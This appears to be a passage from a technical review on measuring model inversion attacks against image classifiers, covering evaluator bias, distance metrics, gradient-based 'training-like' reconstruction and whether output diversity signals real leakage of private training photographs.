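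The true success rates may therefore be even lower than those measured with Gemini. With these error rates, a measured rate of 28% would correspond to a true rate of about 8%. This estimate is rough because Gemini's errors probably vary between attacks and the human sample left out the least clear images. Repeating the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 gave almost the same success rate (29.08% instead of 28.37%), but two versions of one model may make the same errors.

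In another comparison with human judgement, Gemini accepted 15.13% of the non-matching images and the second classifier accepted 43.70%. Gemini therefore seems a better judge than the second classifier, though not a substitute for people.

The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. Without a defence, attacks on a ResNet-101 had a success rate of 84.69% when measured by the second classifier and 28.68% when measured by Gemini. A defence that reuses the early layers of a publicly trained network reduced these rates to 34.17% and 25.09%. Removing some of the network's skip connections, which carry signals past intermediate layers, reduced them to 43.47% and 19.46%. Removing connections was therefore the better of the two defences when measured by Gemini, but not when measured by the second classifier.

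### Leakage that the standard measure misses

A second classifier can also misclassify images that people recognise. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) discusses attacks that train a separate network to reconstruct a classifier's input from its output. Earlier reconstructions from such attacks looked like the original people, but classifiers labelled fewer than 2% of them correctly.

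Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to training that minimises the average difference between pixels. Small details that affect classification contribute little to that average, so the network may reproduce the overall face but miss those details. These attacks can return a different reconstruction for each photograph, whereas GAN-based attacks usually return a few typical images per class. However, the attacker needs the classifier's output for each private photograph, and the variety comes from those outputs. It does not show that someone with only the classifier could recover the photographs.

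Smith and colleagues found that the result can depend heavily on how the second classifier was trained. They scored each attack's reconstructions with both an ordinary Inception network and an adversarially trained one. The table gives the share of FaceScrub reconstructions that each network assigned to the target class.

| Classifier under attack | Ordinary evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
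|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| MixUp, a method that blends training images | 48.8% | 33.1% |
| Weaker adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

The undefended classifier leaked almost twice as much as the one with stronger adversarial training when measured by the ordinary evaluator, but about half as much when measured by the other. Each evaluator seems to recognise images best when they come from a classifier that relies on similar features. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth, and none of their measures uses human judgement. But people also find images made from adversarially trained networks easier to recognise, which suggests that the ordinary evaluator misses some real likenesses.

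A weak search can also make a classifier seem to protect its training data. Smith and colleagues repeated the attacks on the same classifiers with the same generator but different optimisation settings, and kept the best result for each classifier. The success rate, as measured by the ordinary evaluator, rose in 25 of 26 combinations of classifier and dataset. For one defended classifier, it rose from 10.5% to 69.2%, so the original low rate was largely due to a failed search.

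Some of the new successes could be false, since the evaluator was again a classifier trained on the same people. But at least some of the increase is probably real, because the reconstructions for this defended classifier also moved closer to the private photographs in the features of a separate face-recognition network, from a distance of 1.217 to 0.796.

### Evidence for a particular photograph

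Many evaluations report the distance from a reconstruction to the nearest private photograph of the target, usually measured in the features of another network. A short distance does not prove that the attack has reproduced a training example, because a typical face can also be close to a private photograph.

Suppose a network describes each photograph with 512 features, which vary independently around the person's average with a standard deviation of 1. A typical photograph lies about √512, or 22.6, from the average, while two photographs of the same person are typically √1024, or 32, apart. An image at the average is therefore closer to the private photographs than another real photograph of the person would be. Ten copies of that image would get an excellent distance score despite having no variety.

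A better test would compare the reconstruction's distances to training photographs with its distances to photographs of the same person that the classifier never saw. If the distances are similar, the reconstruction may resemble the person, but there is no sign that it reproduces a training photograph. To test a particular photograph, one could retrain the classifier without it and see whether the match disappears.

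In *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, Suhail and Sethi (2024) try to steer a generator towards images that resemble a classifier's training examples. They expect the classifier to be more confident on its training images than on random synthetic ones, and less sensitive to small changes in the training images. They also expect the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights to be smaller for training images, because training has already reduced the loss on them.

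These properties cannot identify a training example by themselves. For cross-entropy, the gradient for the last layer's weights is

(p − e)hᵀ,

where p contains the predicted probabilities, e has a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, and h contains the last hidden features. If a real photograph has a probability of 99%, the target class's entry in p − e is −0.01. For a fooling image with a probability of 99.99%, it is −0.0001. The fooling image may therefore have the smaller gradient, so the term "training-like" is more accurate than "training data" for images found this way.

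Evidence that actual training examples can be reproduced is better in restricted settings. Suhail and Sethi describe work by Haim and colleagues, who reconstructed a substantial share of the training samples of fully connected networks with two classes. Their method relies on regularities that gradient-based training leaves in the weights, and later work extended it to more than two classes. Because the method does not work by raising a class score, its success does not show that a repeated image from activation maximisation is a training example. The weights may also contain individual examples even when a class-score search returns only one typical image.

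### Variety as evidence of leakage

Low diversity can make a classifier seem to leak less than it does. In one of the face experiments by Wang and colleagues, recall was zero, yet a separate face recogniser matched a third of the images to the right person. Recall would be the wrong measure of harm there, because an attacker may need only one good likeness. A search may also return a man without a beard every time, even though the classifier would respond just as strongly to him with one, so the missing beard would reflect the search more than what the classifier had learned.

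A generator's variety can make an attack seem to reveal more about private training data than it does. Jang and colleagues point out that many attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits assumed access to part of MNIST, the classifier's training set. A generator trained on those digits can already draw sevens with different slants and thicknesses. The classifier only has to indicate which images are sevens, and choosing one of ten classes takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The results may cover the class well, but most of their variety comes from data the attacker already had.

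The same problem arises with faces. Wang and colleagues assume that a generator trained on public images can produce images close to the private ones, though not necessarily in the same proportions. If so, the generator can raise recall by supplying lighting and backgrounds that happen to match the private photographs, even if the classifier provided no information about either.

One could test where the variety in backgrounds comes from by training two classifiers on the same people, one on indoor photographs and the other on outdoor ones. If the same generator and search produced mostly indoor scenes from the first classifier and outdoor scenes from the second, the backgrounds would reveal something about the private data. If both classifiers yielded the same mixture, there would be no reason to count the variety as leakage, though a better search might still find a difference.
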